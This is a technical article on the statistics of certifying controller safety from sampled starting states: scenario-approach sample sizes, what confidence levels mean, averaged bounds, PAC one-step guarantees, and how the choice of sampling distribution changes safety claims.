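The largest bound in a sample is the solution to a small optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest h with h ≥ b(xᵢ) for every sampled start. A verifier might prefer a tilted surface that lies above the bounds and gives lower limits where the system behaves well. Finding that surface involves several unknowns, and the scenario approach handles such problems. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) is a tutorial on the method.

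The setting is an optimisation problem with d unknowns and one constraint for every state in a continuous set. The verifier draws N states independently from μ, keeps only their constraints and solves the reduced problem. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the solution violates more than a fraction ε of all the constraints with probability at most

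Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The draws are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The problem is convex in the unknowns. For a constraint this means that if two choices of the unknowns satisfy it, every choice on the straight line between them does too.
- The reduced problem has exactly one solution. If there are ties, the verifier can pick the solution with the smallest norm.

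The problem needs to be convex only in the unknowns. The constraints can depend on the sampled state in any way, including as a narrow tent in b. Campi and colleagues show this with a noise-cancelling controller whose cost depends on two uncertain quantities through sines and exponentials. They draw 5,206 pairs of these quantities uniformly and fit two controller settings and a cost limit, which comes out at 1.16. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the cost stays below that limit for all but 1% of the possible machines.

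With d = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ᴺ, and the theorem reproduces the result for the largest bound. Many papers use a simpler sufficient size,

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d),

which is easy to compute but wasteful. For ε = 0.01:

| Unknowns d | β | Draws by the exact sum | Draws by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 299 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 688 | 1,582 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ | about 1,650 | 2,903 |
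| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 2,900 | 5,206 |

A verifier who only needs to certify a fixed threshold or a largest bound should count directly, because the simple formula more than doubles the work for the same claim.

The d in these formulas is the number of unknowns, not of state coordinates, but it can grow with the number of coordinates, depending on the surface chosen. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, fit polynomials to verification results at sampled parameter values. A quadratic in four parameters has 15 coefficients, which with an error margin makes 16 unknowns, and the simple formula then requires 3,800 draws at ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. Ten parameters give 67 unknowns and require 14,000 draws. Chi and colleagues also report that the certified fit can overfit at the prescribed sample sizes,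 so their experiments use a smoothed fit, which they call an empirical surrogate. They fix the regions it produces and then evaluate them on fresh independent samples, which again amounts to counting violations.

*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) builds on newer results that do not require convexity. These results replace d with the smallest number of samples that would have been enough to produce the same solution, counted after solving. The draws must still be independent, and the solution must change when a new sample violates it and stay the same when none does. The general formula can give a looser limit than a direct argument. For the largest of 299 bounds, the number of samples needed is 1, and at β = 0.05 the general formula limits the violating fraction to about 2.3%, while the direct argument limits it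 to 1%.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level means that, for any system, at most 5% of repetitions of the sampling procedure lead to a false report. It does not mean that this particular controller has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. The violating fraction is a fixed number, so once the verifier has drawn the sample, the report that this fraction is at most 1% is either true or false.

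The difference matters when many controllers go through the same test. If 1,000 controllers each have a violating fraction of 1.1%, each has a 0.037 probability of showing no violations in 299 draws. About 37 of them would therefore be reported as "at most 1%, with 95% confidence", and all 37 reports would be false. The test would still meet its stated confidence level, because it passes fewer than 5% of controllers whose violating fraction exceeds 1%. Estimating how likely a passing controller is to be good also requires knowing how common good controllers were before testing. Choosing a smaller β is an easy way to reduce false reports. With 688 draws, only about one such controller in 2,000 would pass.

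Since the confidence comes entirely from the random draws, a regular grid has none. In the small example, 500 evenly spaced starts at 0.001, 0.003 and so on up to 0.999 all get a bound of 0.03, because the two nearest the peak sit exactly at the feet of the tent. Putting N = 500 into the rule for clean samples would give a limit of 0.6% on the violating fraction, which happens to be true. Now take a system that is safe only within a millionth of those 500 starts. The grid gives the same clean result, the violating fraction is 99.9%, and repeating the test gives the same wrong answer every time. (A grid becomes useful when the verifier also knows how fast p can change between its points.)

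Dependent random draws cause a milder version of the same problem. Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case of drawing the same constraint N times, which is as informative as drawing it once. If a verifier draws ten initial states and adds 29 close neighbours of each, the sample has 300 members but only ten independent draws. Ten independent draws without a violation limit the violating fraction to 26% at 95% confidence.

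Starts that an engineer picks by hand don't qualify either, because they aren't drawn from a stated distribution. They may still be the best way to find failures. Someone who knows that the controller in the small example switches actions at x = 0.4 would try that start first and find the peak with a single check, whereas uniform sampling needs 1,497 draws for a 95% chance of landing anywhere on the tent. A verifier can use both kinds of start, as long as only the random draws count towards N and k and the report lists the hand-picked failures separately.

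## What does an average of certified bounds guarantee?

Counting violations turns each certified bound into a yes or a no. A verifier who averages the bounds uses their sizes as well, and gets a claim about a different quantity, the failure rate. Since p(x) ≤ b(x) at every start, the inequality survives averaging under any distribution μ:

∫ p(x) dμ(x) ≤ ∫ b(x) dμ(x).

In the small example, this is 0.01089 ≤ 0.03089. A run whose start comes from μ therefore fails with probability at most 0.03089.

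A verifier with cell bounds can calculate the right-hand side exactly, by weighting each cell's bound by the cell's probability under μ. With ten equal cells the result is 0.208. A verifier with point bounds has only a sample average, and the sampled starts may happen to be better than typical ones. Hoeffding's inequality covers this risk for independent draws of any quantity between 0 and 1. With confidence 1 − β,

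∫ b(x) dμ(x) ≤ (b(x₁) + … + b(x_N)) / N + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the last term is 0.039. A typical sample from the example averages about 0.031, so the verifier can report a failure rate of at most 0.070, and more than half of that is allowance for sampling. The allowance shrinks only with the square root of N: getting it down to 0.01 takes 14,979 draws, and 0.001 takes about 1.5 million. (Empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the observed spread, need far fewer draws when most of the values are alike.)

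Plain simulation would give a better bound on the failure rate. If the verifier simulates one run from each of 1,000 starts, about 11 fail, and the binomial upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.8%. Certified bounds are worth computing when the reader also wants information about individual starts, which single runs can't provide.

### Who can use an average

The average suits an operator who makes many independent runs with starts that follow μ. Over 10,000 runs in the example, the expected number of failures is 109, and the bounds guarantee that it is at most 309. Independence keeps the actual count close to the expected one.

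An engineer who knows that the next run starts at x = 0.4 should use the bound there, 0.92. The same bound applies if an opponent can choose the start, because the opponent will choose the worst one, x = 0.4.

A less obvious case is when each robot starts repeatedly from the same state. Suppose each of 1,000 robots begins every run from its own charging station, and the stations are spread uniformly over [0, 1]. About two stations lie inside the tent, and robots based there fail in 45.5% of their runs on average, while all the others fail in 1%. The average correctly predicts the fleet's total failures but greatly understates the failure rate that the owners of those two robots will see.

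### What a low average permits

If a share s of starts has a failure probability of at least t, those starts alone contribute at least s · t to the average. Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality:

μ({ x : p(x) ≥ t }) ≤ (mean of p) / t.

If the certified upper bounds on failure probability have a mean of 0.03, up to 6% of starts could fail at least half the time, or up to 3% could fail every time. Nobody can lower these limits without further information. For example, a machine that always fails from 3% of its starts and never from the rest has a mean failure probability of exactly 0.03.

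The inequality is an inefficient way to bound the share of bad starts. To conclude from the mean alone that at most 1% of starts have p(x) ≥ 0.03, the mean must be 0.0003 or less. Counting violations supports nearly the same claim after 299 draws with no violations.

The table gives four summaries for the small example and for two other machines with the same mean. The "flat" machine has p(x) = 0.01089 everywhere. The "block" machine always fails from 1.089% of starts and never fails from the rest.

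| Summary | Example, from p | Example, from b | Flat machine, from p | Block machine, from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01089 | 0.03089 | 0.01089 | 0.01089 |
| 99% quantile | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01089 | 1 |
| 99.9% quantile | 0.455 | 0.475 | 0.01089 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.01089 | 1 |
| Share at or below 0.03 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 98.9% |

The 99% quantile is the smallest value that p stays at or below for 99% of starts. In the example, it does not reflect the tent at all, and the 99.9% quantile is halfway up the tent. Like a count of violations, a quantile or a share below a threshold does not limit how bad the remaining starts can be.

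Averages become more misleading when researchers compete on them, as they have with image classifiers. A certificate for an image classifier is a radius, and no change to the image smaller than that radius can alter the classifier's answer. Papers on randomized smoothing, a certification technique, rank methods by the average radius over test images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. They also found that existing training methods raise the average while making the classifier less robust on hard images. By discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones, they matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

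A failure bound can't fall below 0, so easy starts can improve the average only so far, whereas easy images can raise an average radius without limit. But gains on easy starts can still outweigh losses on hard ones. Suppose retraining lowers the bound in the small example from 0.03 to 0.02 outside the tent and makes failure certain everywhere inside it. The average bound falls from 0.0309 to 0.0220, so anyone who judges by the average will prefer the new controller.

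### Loose bounds or dangerous starts

A high average bound, like a high bound in a single cell, may come from a loose proof rather than a dangerous machine. In the small example, looseness accounts for about two thirds of the average bound. Simulating many runs from the same starts that have bounds helps to separate the two. The simulated average estimates the danger, and the average bound minus the simulated average estimates the looseness.

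Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, include such a comparison for a noisy model of two interacting species. The safe set is a disc of radius 1, and the horizon is a single step. The proven bounds come from sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial certificate and requires the model's equations. Converted to failure probabilities, the results are:

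| Start | Proven bound | Simulated failure rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.80, −0.50) | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.445 |
| (−0.80, 0.59) | 0.977 | 0.310 | 0.667 |
| (0.07, −0.90) | 0.566 | 0.166 | 0.400 |
| (0.10, 0.84) | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.236 |
| (−0.03, 0.15) | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| (−0.01, −0.10) | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.481 | 0.189 | 0.292 |

So about 60% of the average bound is looseness, but the danger is real too: from the first start, the system leaves the disc more often than not. The six states lie along one simulated run, so the averages describe only those states. (The exact probabilities are easy to work out by hand. The simulated rates miss them by up to 0.005, about ten times the error one would expect from the stated million draws per state, though this hardly matters here.)

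Repeating the proof with more computation also reveals slack in the bound, as refinement did for the pendulum map. Wicker and colleagues did this for one step of a simulated car with a 25-dimensional state. Their method samples weights of the Bayesian network that models the car, and the bound improved considerably when they drew more samples.

### Guarantees with two levels

Some recent guarantees give two probabilities instead of an average, one for the states and one for the noise. In their paper on one-step certification, Wu and colleagues treat the machine as a black box. The verifier knows neither the equations of motion nor the distribution of the disturbances, and can only observe where the machine goes from a given state. They give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, for at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set, a machine starting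 there is still in the safe set one step later with probability at least 1 − α₂. They draw states uniformly from the safe set, so the share is measured by volume.

In the simplest of the three schemes, the verifier draws N states and observes one step from each. The scenario approach then gives an upper bound, α₁α₂, on the probability that a new state with a new disturbance leads out of the safe set. This probability is an average over states, so Markov's inequality limits the fraction of states with a high one-step failure probability. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the average is at most 0.0025, so at most 5% of states can have a one-step failure probability of 5% or more.

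Wu and colleagues call the two-level statement more refined than the average. It is easier to interpret but contains less information. An average of 0.0025 also implies that at most 25% of states fail with probability 1% or more, and that at most 0.25% fail with certainty. The 5% and 5% pair alone allows an average of nearly 0.0975, 39 times higher, so a paper that has proved the average should report it.

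The test behind this scheme accepts exactly when no sampled step leaves the safe set. It fits a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and −1 outside it, and requires h(next state) ≥ γ · h(current state) − ξ for every sampled step, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 and ξ is a slack made as small as possible. The test accepts if ξ = 0. If every sampled step stays in the safe set, h = 0 throughout that set satisfies every condition with ξ = 0. If any step leaves, ξ must be at least 1. The rule for clean samples therefore applies. For δ = 10⁻⁶, that rule requires 5,520 draws, whereas the scenario formula in the paper requires between 15,053 and 114,253, depending on the number of coefficients in h.

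The second scheme draws fewer states and observes several steps from each, which requires a simulator or a machine that can return to the same state. For a system with two coordinates, the paper uses 3,764 states with 45 steps each to reach the same 5% and 5%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is conservative here because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. If a state's one-step failure probability is at least 5%, the chance of seeing no failure in 45 independent steps is at most 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.10, so the chance of seeing a failure is at least 90%. The scenario approach guarantees that at most 1% of newly drawn states would produce a failure in their 45 steps, so at most 0.01 / 0.90, or 1.1%, of states can have a one-step failure probability of 5% or more.

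The third scheme samples in the same way as the second, but its bound on the one-step failure probability varies from state to state and is guaranteed to hold for at least 95% of states. At the six states in the table above, these bounds average 0.293, which is much closer to the simulated 0.189 than the proven 0.481 is. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, though, because the sum-of-squares bound holds at every state, while the sampled bound may be wrong at up to 5% of states, and a reader can't tell whether those include any of the six.

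Wu and colleagues tested the schemes on nine simulated systems with two to seven coordinates. The first two schemes accepted five systems and rejected four. The third produced a bound for all nine, with one-step averages between 0.01 and 0.51. In the driving simulator CARLA, when a car had to keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h, all three schemes gave guarantees, and none of 1,000 simulated runs left the range. A harder task required a car with a learned controller to stay 5 to 15 metres behind another car whose speed varied at random. The first scheme failed even with α₁ and α₂ at 0.5, and the third gave an average one-step bound of 0.16.

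### Why safe steps need not make a safe run

Wu and colleagues propose applying the one-step guarantee at every step of a run. They argue that the share by volume stays valid over time because safety depends on where the state lies, not on how often the machine visits it. The share does stay valid, but it gives the probability that the current state is good only if that state is drawn uniformly from the safe set. After the first step, the dynamics determine where the machine is, so a uniform draw can't be assumed.

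In a variant of the small example, the safe set is [0, 1], and the machine leaves it at the next step from any state strictly between 0.399 and 0.401. From every other state, it moves to 0.4. Then 99.8% of states have a one-step failure probability of zero, yet every run that begins in one of them reaches 0.4 after one step and is outside the safe set after two. A sample of 15,053 states would reveal the problem, because about 30 of them would fall in the interval. If the interval were only a hundred-thousandth as long as the safe set, 86% of samples of this size would contain no state from it, and every run would still fail.

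The example is artificial, but a controller that works well does bring the machine from many different starting states to a few operating points. A uniform sample may contain hardly any states near those points.

Further assumptions can extend a one-step bound to several steps. If the state still follows the uniform distribution at every later step, the failure probability over T steps is at most T times the one-step average. For 20 steps and an average of 0.0025, that is 5%. If instead every state has a one-step failure probability of at most 5%, the bound over 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, which is sound but too loose to be very useful.

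The more reliable remedy is to certify the whole horizon from the start, so that b(x) bounds the probability of failure at any step of the run. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) made partial progress towards this by using a small set of long runs to estimate the required horizon. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) address finite horizons for machines with known equations in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*.

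Runs without a time limit need more than sampling, because finitely many samples constrain only finitely many disturbances. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) first computes a robust invariant set, a region that no possible disturbance can push the machine out of. It then uses sampled disturbances to certify a set of starts from which the machine probably reaches that region within a finite time, staying safe on the way. With confidence 1 − δ, every start in the certified set, with no fraction exempted, has at least the required probability of staying safe forever. The verifier must know the equations of motion and the full range of possible disturbances.

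### When each bound is itself an estimate

So far, every b(x) has been a proven bound. If the verifier instead estimates the bound at each start from simulated runs, with confidence 1 − γ, each bound has up to a γ chance of being too low. Over N starts, the probability that at least one is too low is at most Nγ. For 1,000 starts and γ = 0.05, Nγ is 50, which is useless as a limit on a probability, and around 50 of the bounds may be wrong. To publish a map in which all 1,000 bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the verifier can set γ = 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. With 1,000 runs per start, this less than doubles Hoeffding's allowance at each start, from 0.039 to 0.070.

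A claim about the average or the violating fraction doesn't require every bound to be right, so it needs a much smaller correction:

- For the average, each wrong bound can hide a failure probability of at most 1, and a share of at most γ of the bounds is wrong on average. Adding γ once to the limit on the failure rate is enough.
- For the violating fraction, a bad start gets a bound above α with probability at least 1 − γ. Dividing the limit by 1 − γ is enough, so with γ = 0.05 a limit of 1% becomes 1.05%.

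Both corrections assume fresh, independent simulations at each start. The confidence 1 − β still has to account for the random sampling of the starts, and a verifier who makes several claims from the same data has to divide β among them. In a footnote to the one-step paper, Wu and colleagues criticise another method for using the same β at several stages without dividing it.

Estimated cell bounds have another weakness, because random draws within a cell reveal only the cell's average. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address both problems for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals and estimate the probability of detection in each. With |S| intervals and a total error probability of α, they allow each estimate an error probability of α/|S|,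 so all the estimates hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − α.

Each estimate still describes only an average over its interval. In a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, the probability of detection falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres, and averages 0.50 over that interval. A large sample gives a narrow range around 0.50 that excludes both 0.62 and 0.38. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each range by the amount that the curve changes within the interval. Their proof assumes that the true probability changes by no more than this amount within the interval. In the test, the widened range for the car's probability of safety contained the simulated value at every interval width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only when the intervals were very short.

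## How does the choice of sampling distribution change the claim?

The statement "99% of initial states are safe" has no definite meaning without a specified distribution. Suppose a machine may start anywhere in a disc of radius 1 and fails exactly when it starts within 0.1 of the centre. Sampling starts uniformly by area gives a violating fraction of 0.1² = 1%. Sampling a direction and a distance from the centre, both uniformly, gives 10%. Both figures are correct. They differ because the second method puts half of the starts within 0.5 of the centre, a region with only a quarter of the area.

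Other sampling distributions can give any violating fraction from 0 to 1. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) study machines with uncertain parameters and point out that the fraction is 0 if the distribution covers only parameter values that meet the requirement, and 1 if it covers only values that violate it. They call the resulting probability "meaningless" unless there is some reason for the chosen distribution.

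### Uniform in which coordinates?

Both verifiers of the disc could say they sampled uniformly. Changing units from metres to feet doesn't affect a uniform distribution, but a nonlinear change of coordinates does.

Suppose a car's initial speed lies between 0 and 30 m/s. Drawing the speed uniformly puts 10% of starts above 27 m/s. Drawing the braking distance uniformly instead raises that to 19%, because braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. The difference can be larger for angles. For a tumbling drone, drawing the angle between its rotor axis and the vertical uniformly from 0° to 180° puts 5.6% of starts within 10° of upright, compared with 0.76% when drawing the axis uniformly over the sphere of directions.

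Variables without a natural limit, such as wind speed, have no uniform distribution, because a constant density over an infinite range can't add up to 1. The verifier has to choose a cut-off, which becomes part of the claim. If the verifier chooses the outer radius of the disc, doubling it lowers the violating fraction by area from 1% to 0.25% without any change to the machine.

### The case for sampling uniformly

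Engineers often know the limits of each uncertain quantity and nothing else about it. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, asked whether they can still make a claim about probability. They proved that in a large class of distributions the uniform one is the worst case, under three conditions:

- The uncertain quantities vary independently of one another.
- Each quantity has a density that is symmetric about its nominal (intended) value and never rises with distance from it.
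- The set of good values is convex and symmetric, so if it contains some deviation from the nominal values, it also contains the opposite deviation.

A verifier who knows that these conditions hold, samples uniformly and finds that 99% of values are good can then claim at least 99% for every distribution in the class. (Bai and colleagues' summary of the theorem has "nondecreasing" densities, evidently a slip.)

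The reason is easiest to see with a single quantity. Any density in the class is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals [−t, t], where 0 is the nominal value. A convex symmetric good set is an interval [−a, a]. It covers all of [−t, t] if t is at most a, and a share a/t otherwise. That share is smallest when t is as large as possible, so the uniform distribution over the full range gives the good set its lowest probability.

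*Worst-case distribution analysis of stochastic programs* (Shapiro, 2004) extended the result from probabilities to averages. Suppose the success probability 1 − p(x) is the same at opposite deviations, and the starts that exceed any given success probability form a convex set. Then the uniform distribution gives the highest average failure probability in the class.

The small example does not meet the condition on the good set. With 0.5 as the nominal start, the starts with a bound of at most 0.03 form two intervals with a gap at the tent, so the set is neither convex nor symmetric about 0.5. Lagoa and Barmish (2002) report in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* that, for a good set of any shape, the search for the worst distribution can be limited to uniform ones, but possibly over a narrower range around the nominal value. Here that range is [0.399, 0.601], the narrowest one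 that contains the whole tent. It puts 0.002/0.202 = 0.99% of starts in the tent, five times the 0.2% from uniform sampling over [0, 1]. If the nominal start were 0.4, the worst distribution would always start there, and the violating fraction would be 100%.

The disc fails for a similar reason. For distributions that depend only on the distance from the centre, Lagoa and Barmish require only that the good set be star-shaped, meaning that a good start stays good when it moves straight towards the centre. In the disc, such a move ends in the bad region. If the bad 1% of the area lay at the rim instead, the good set would be star-shaped, and drawing the distance uniformly would give a violating fraction of 0.5% rather than 1%. Uniform sampling over the area is therefore cautious when failures lie far from the nominal start, but it can be much too optimistic when they lie close to it. Engineers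 usually tune a controller around its nominal conditions, so failures tend to lie far from them, but a learned controller may fail anywhere.

Lagoa and Barmish give an example of a circuit that has two uncertain capacitors and an output that must not exceed 96.3 volts. If both capacitances are uniformly distributed over their full ranges, the circuit meets the limit with a probability of about 0.69. Under the worst distribution in the class, which is uniform over a small rectangle around the nominal values, the probability is 0.486. They describe the first figure as more than 50% larger than the second, but it is 42% larger. They found the rectangle by trying many sizes, which they say becomes impractical with many uncertain quantities.

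They also describe a fallback for verifiers who can prove whole regions safe. The verifier samples uniformly, but passes a start only if it and every start in the box between it and the nominal start are safe. Apart from sampling error, the share that passes is a lower limit on the safe fraction under every distribution in the class. In the small example, every start below 0.401 fails this test, either because it lies in the tent or because the tent lies between it and 0.5. Only 59.9% of starts pass, so the upper limit on the violating fraction is 40.1%, while the true worst case is 0.99%.

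Bai and colleagues object that good sets in control problems are generally not convex and symmetric. They defend uniform sampling with two theorems that put no condition on the shape of the good set. In the first, the volume of the bad set is fixed but its location is unknown. The probability of the bad set always equals its share of the volume under the uniform distribution, but it can be higher or lower under a non-uniform one, depending on where the set lies. This is close to circular because, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the optimal distribution is whichever one defines "volume". The theorem does not justify using volume as the measure.

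Their other theorem concerns the search for the worst start. It covers all functions that change by at most L per unit of distance. To get within ε of the maximum of any such function, they argue, the uniform distribution needs the fewest draws, because every other density is thin somewhere and the peak may lie there. In the small example L is 890, and it takes 13,330 uniform draws to have a 95% chance of sampling a value of p within 0.1 of the peak. (The proof overlooks the edges of the region, where a peak has starts on only one side of it. A density that is slightly higher near the edges can do better.)

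### Volume or frequency?

Wu and colleagues defend the uniform distribution on different grounds, arguing that it measures the extent of the safe set, not how often the machine visits each part. This is practical because two laboratories can compare shares by volume without knowing where either machine will operate. But a share by volume is not a failure rate. Wu and colleagues also note that their proofs work for any distribution of states, provided that the samples come from it, so the proofs give no reason to prefer volume either.

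An operator needs to know how often the system will encounter states that were not proved safe. The 90.3% coverage for ACAS Xu doesn't measure this, because it weights all parts of the sensor circle equally. In evenly spread traffic, an aircraft's forward motion means it meets more intruders from ahead than from behind. Since proofs failed most often for intruders from ahead on the left or right, coverage weighted by actual encounters would probably be below 90.3%.

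Chi and colleagues sample the unknown parameters of a model rather than its initial states. They regard weighting parameter values by their likelihood in operation as the natural choice for questions about robustness. They say the distribution can come from operational data or be assumed for testing, and they state that their own experiments assume a uniform one. Readers of any sampled result need to know which distribution was used and whether it was assumed.

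The simplest way to use operational data is to use logged starts as the sample instead of estimating ν. If a verifier computes b at 299 logged starts and b never exceeds 0.03, the rule for clean samples gives 95% confidence that b exceeds 0.03 on at most 1% of real starts. This works only if the logged starts are independent draws from ν, and 299 starts from a single robot's charging station are not independent draws from ν. Logs also provide little information about regions they do not contain. If none of 1,000 independent logged starts falls in a region chosen beforehand, the 95% confidence bound still allows up to 0.3% of real starts to fall there.

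Fitting a density to the logs lets the verifier draw as many starts as needed, but the fit can spread out the narrow clusters that matter most. Suppose 20% of real starts fall inside the tent, and the verifier fits a histogram with 20 bars on [0, 1]. The histogram spreads that cluster over the two bars that meet at 0.4, which together are 50 times as wide as the tent. Sampling from the histogram would give a violating fraction of about 0.6% instead of 20%.

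The distribution ν can also drift after verification because of a new depot, a worn sensor or a change of season. The confidence 1 − β doesn't cover this drift, only the risk of an unrepresentative sample from the original ν. In the small example, each further percentage point of starts that moves into the tent adds 0.00445 to the mean of b. An operator who computes b at every new start will soon notice a large shift. If 20% of starts now fall in the tent, the chance that at least one of 14 new starts does is more than 95%, but if only 1% do, it takes 299 new starts to reach that chance.

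### Moving a claim from one distribution to another

Suppose the verifier in the small example sampled uniformly, but 20% of real starts are spread evenly within the tent and the other 80% evenly over the rest of [0, 1]. Under the real distribution, the violating fraction rises from 0.2% to 20%, the mean of b from 0.031 to 0.119, and the true failure rate from 0.011 to 0.099.

A verifier who knows less about ν can still transfer the claim by using a limit on the density ratio. If the density of ν is at most C times that of μ everywhere, then ν(A) ≤ C · μ(A) for every set A of starts. In the example, the ratio is 0.2/0.002 = 100 inside the tent and about 0.8 outside it, so C = 100. The limit on the violating fraction is therefore 100 · 0.2% = 20%, which equals the true fraction.

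Multiplying the mean of b by 100 gives 3.09, which is useless as a limit on a probability. But if m is the smallest value of b, only the excess over m has to be multiplied:

∫ b(x) dν(x) ≤ m + C · (∫ b(x) dμ(x) − m).

With m = 0.03 this gives 0.03 + 100 · 0.00089 = 0.119, which is also exactly right.

Uniform sampling needs many more draws when the ratio C is large. If C = 100, the verifier has to show that at most 0.01% of uniform starts are violations to show that at most 1% of real starts are. This takes 29,956 draws without a violation, compared with 299 draws from ν.

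The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to the same set. It leads to limits that add instead of multiplying:

ν(A) ≤ μ(A) + τ, and ∫ b(x) dν(x) ≤ ∫ b(x) dμ(x) + τ · (max b − min b).

In the example, τ is 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.198. The limit on the violating fraction is again 20%, but the limit on the mean of b is 0.207, well above its true value of 0.119. The table compares the two tools on the violating fraction. The first row is for the disc, and the other rows start from uniform sampling in the small example.

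| Real starts | Violating fraction under μ | Limit from density ratio | Limit from total variation | Violating fraction under ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre uniform, not area | 1% | None | 26% | 10% |
| 20% in the tent | 0.2% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in an equally narrow interval near 0.7 | 0.2% | 20% | 20% | 0.16% |
| All in [0, 0.5], uniformly | 0.2% | 0.4% | 50.2% | 0.4% |
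| All at 0.4 | 0.2% | None | 100% | 100% |

Neither tool accounts for where the extra starts fall, so a harmless cluster near 0.7 gets the same limit as a cluster in the tent. With the density ratio, a small claimed probability stays small, as in the fourth row, but the method requires a cap on the density of ν everywhere, which is hard to get from logs. In the disc, the ratio is 1/(2r) at distance r from the centre, so it grows without limit near the centre. Total variation always gives an answer, but a difference of only 0.05 between the distributions changes a claim of "at most 1%" to "at most 6%".

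### Starts that the verifier never drew

If real starts can fall where μ has probability zero, no finite C exists, because any multiple of zero is zero. For example, if a verifier removes the tent from the sampling distribution, a sample with no failures gives no evidence about real starts inside the tent. The safe correction is to count all such starts as failures and add their total probability under ν to the limit on the failure rate.

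That correction can matter more than the results inside the sampled region. In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) compare two controllers for a machine with two uncertain parameters. Controller A keeps the machine stable for every pair of values in a box, and controller B does so for 99.98% of the box by volume. In use, the parameters follow bell curves, and 9% of pairs fall outside the box. Controller A then has a 2.3% probability of making the machine unstable, 112 times B's probability. With other settings, only 1% of pairs fall outside the box, and A is about 22,000 times as likely as B to make the machine unstable.

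All of A's failures come from values that its proof did not cover, though the machine is very simple and Chen and colleagues chose the example to argue against worst-case design. The same three researchers argue in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* that designers rarely know how much probability a box of a given size contains. They recommend plotting the good share for a wide range of sizes instead of reporting it for one. For the disc, the plot would show a good share of 0% for every radius up to 0.1, rising to 99% at radius 1. This would reveal the bad centre, which can't be seen from the 99% figure alone.

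### When someone else picks the start

If an opponent can choose the initial state, only the worst case matters. In the small example, that is the bound of 0.92, not the violating fraction of 0.2% or the mean bound of 0.031.

Many situations lie between a known initial distribution and an opponent who can choose any initial state. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) handle these by calculating the highest failure probability over a set of initial distributions. One of their test cases is a simulated F1Tenth car, a small racing car that estimates its position with a laser scanner and a neural network. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. Watson and colleagues model the states as a finite grid, so they can compute a failure probability for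 each one, though they estimate the network's error rates from simulated scans. Finding the worst distribution is then a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

Every start in the table is at the beginning of a segment, at most two grid positions from the centre line, and faces within 45° of straight ahead. In each column, at least 90% of starts must meet a further condition, and an opponent chooses the rest.

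| Track | 90% centred and facing straight ahead | 90% within one position of the centre | 90% on the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Right turn, two straights, left turn | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| Four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On four left turns, the same car with the same controller has a worst-case failure probability of 0.338 or 0.804, depending only on which initial distributions are permitted. On the mixed track, the choice hardly matters. The 0.338 for left turns is a weighted average of the failure probabilities from the centred start (90%) and the worst start (10%). Since the worst start must have a failure probability of at least 0.804, the centred start's must be between 0.26 and 0.29, so the car is poor at left turns even when it starts centred. With no restriction on the distribution,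 the calculation returns the largest failure probability of any single state, because an opponent can always choose that state.

Watson and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, finding all the initial distributions that keep the failure probability within a given acceptable limit. The verifier in the small example can do the same with the ten cell bounds. The bound is 0.03 in eight cells and 0.92 in the two cells between 0.3 and 0.5, so the failure rate is at most 0.05 as long as no more than 2.2% of starts fall in those two. An operator can check this condition against the logs, and the claim holds for any ν that meets it.

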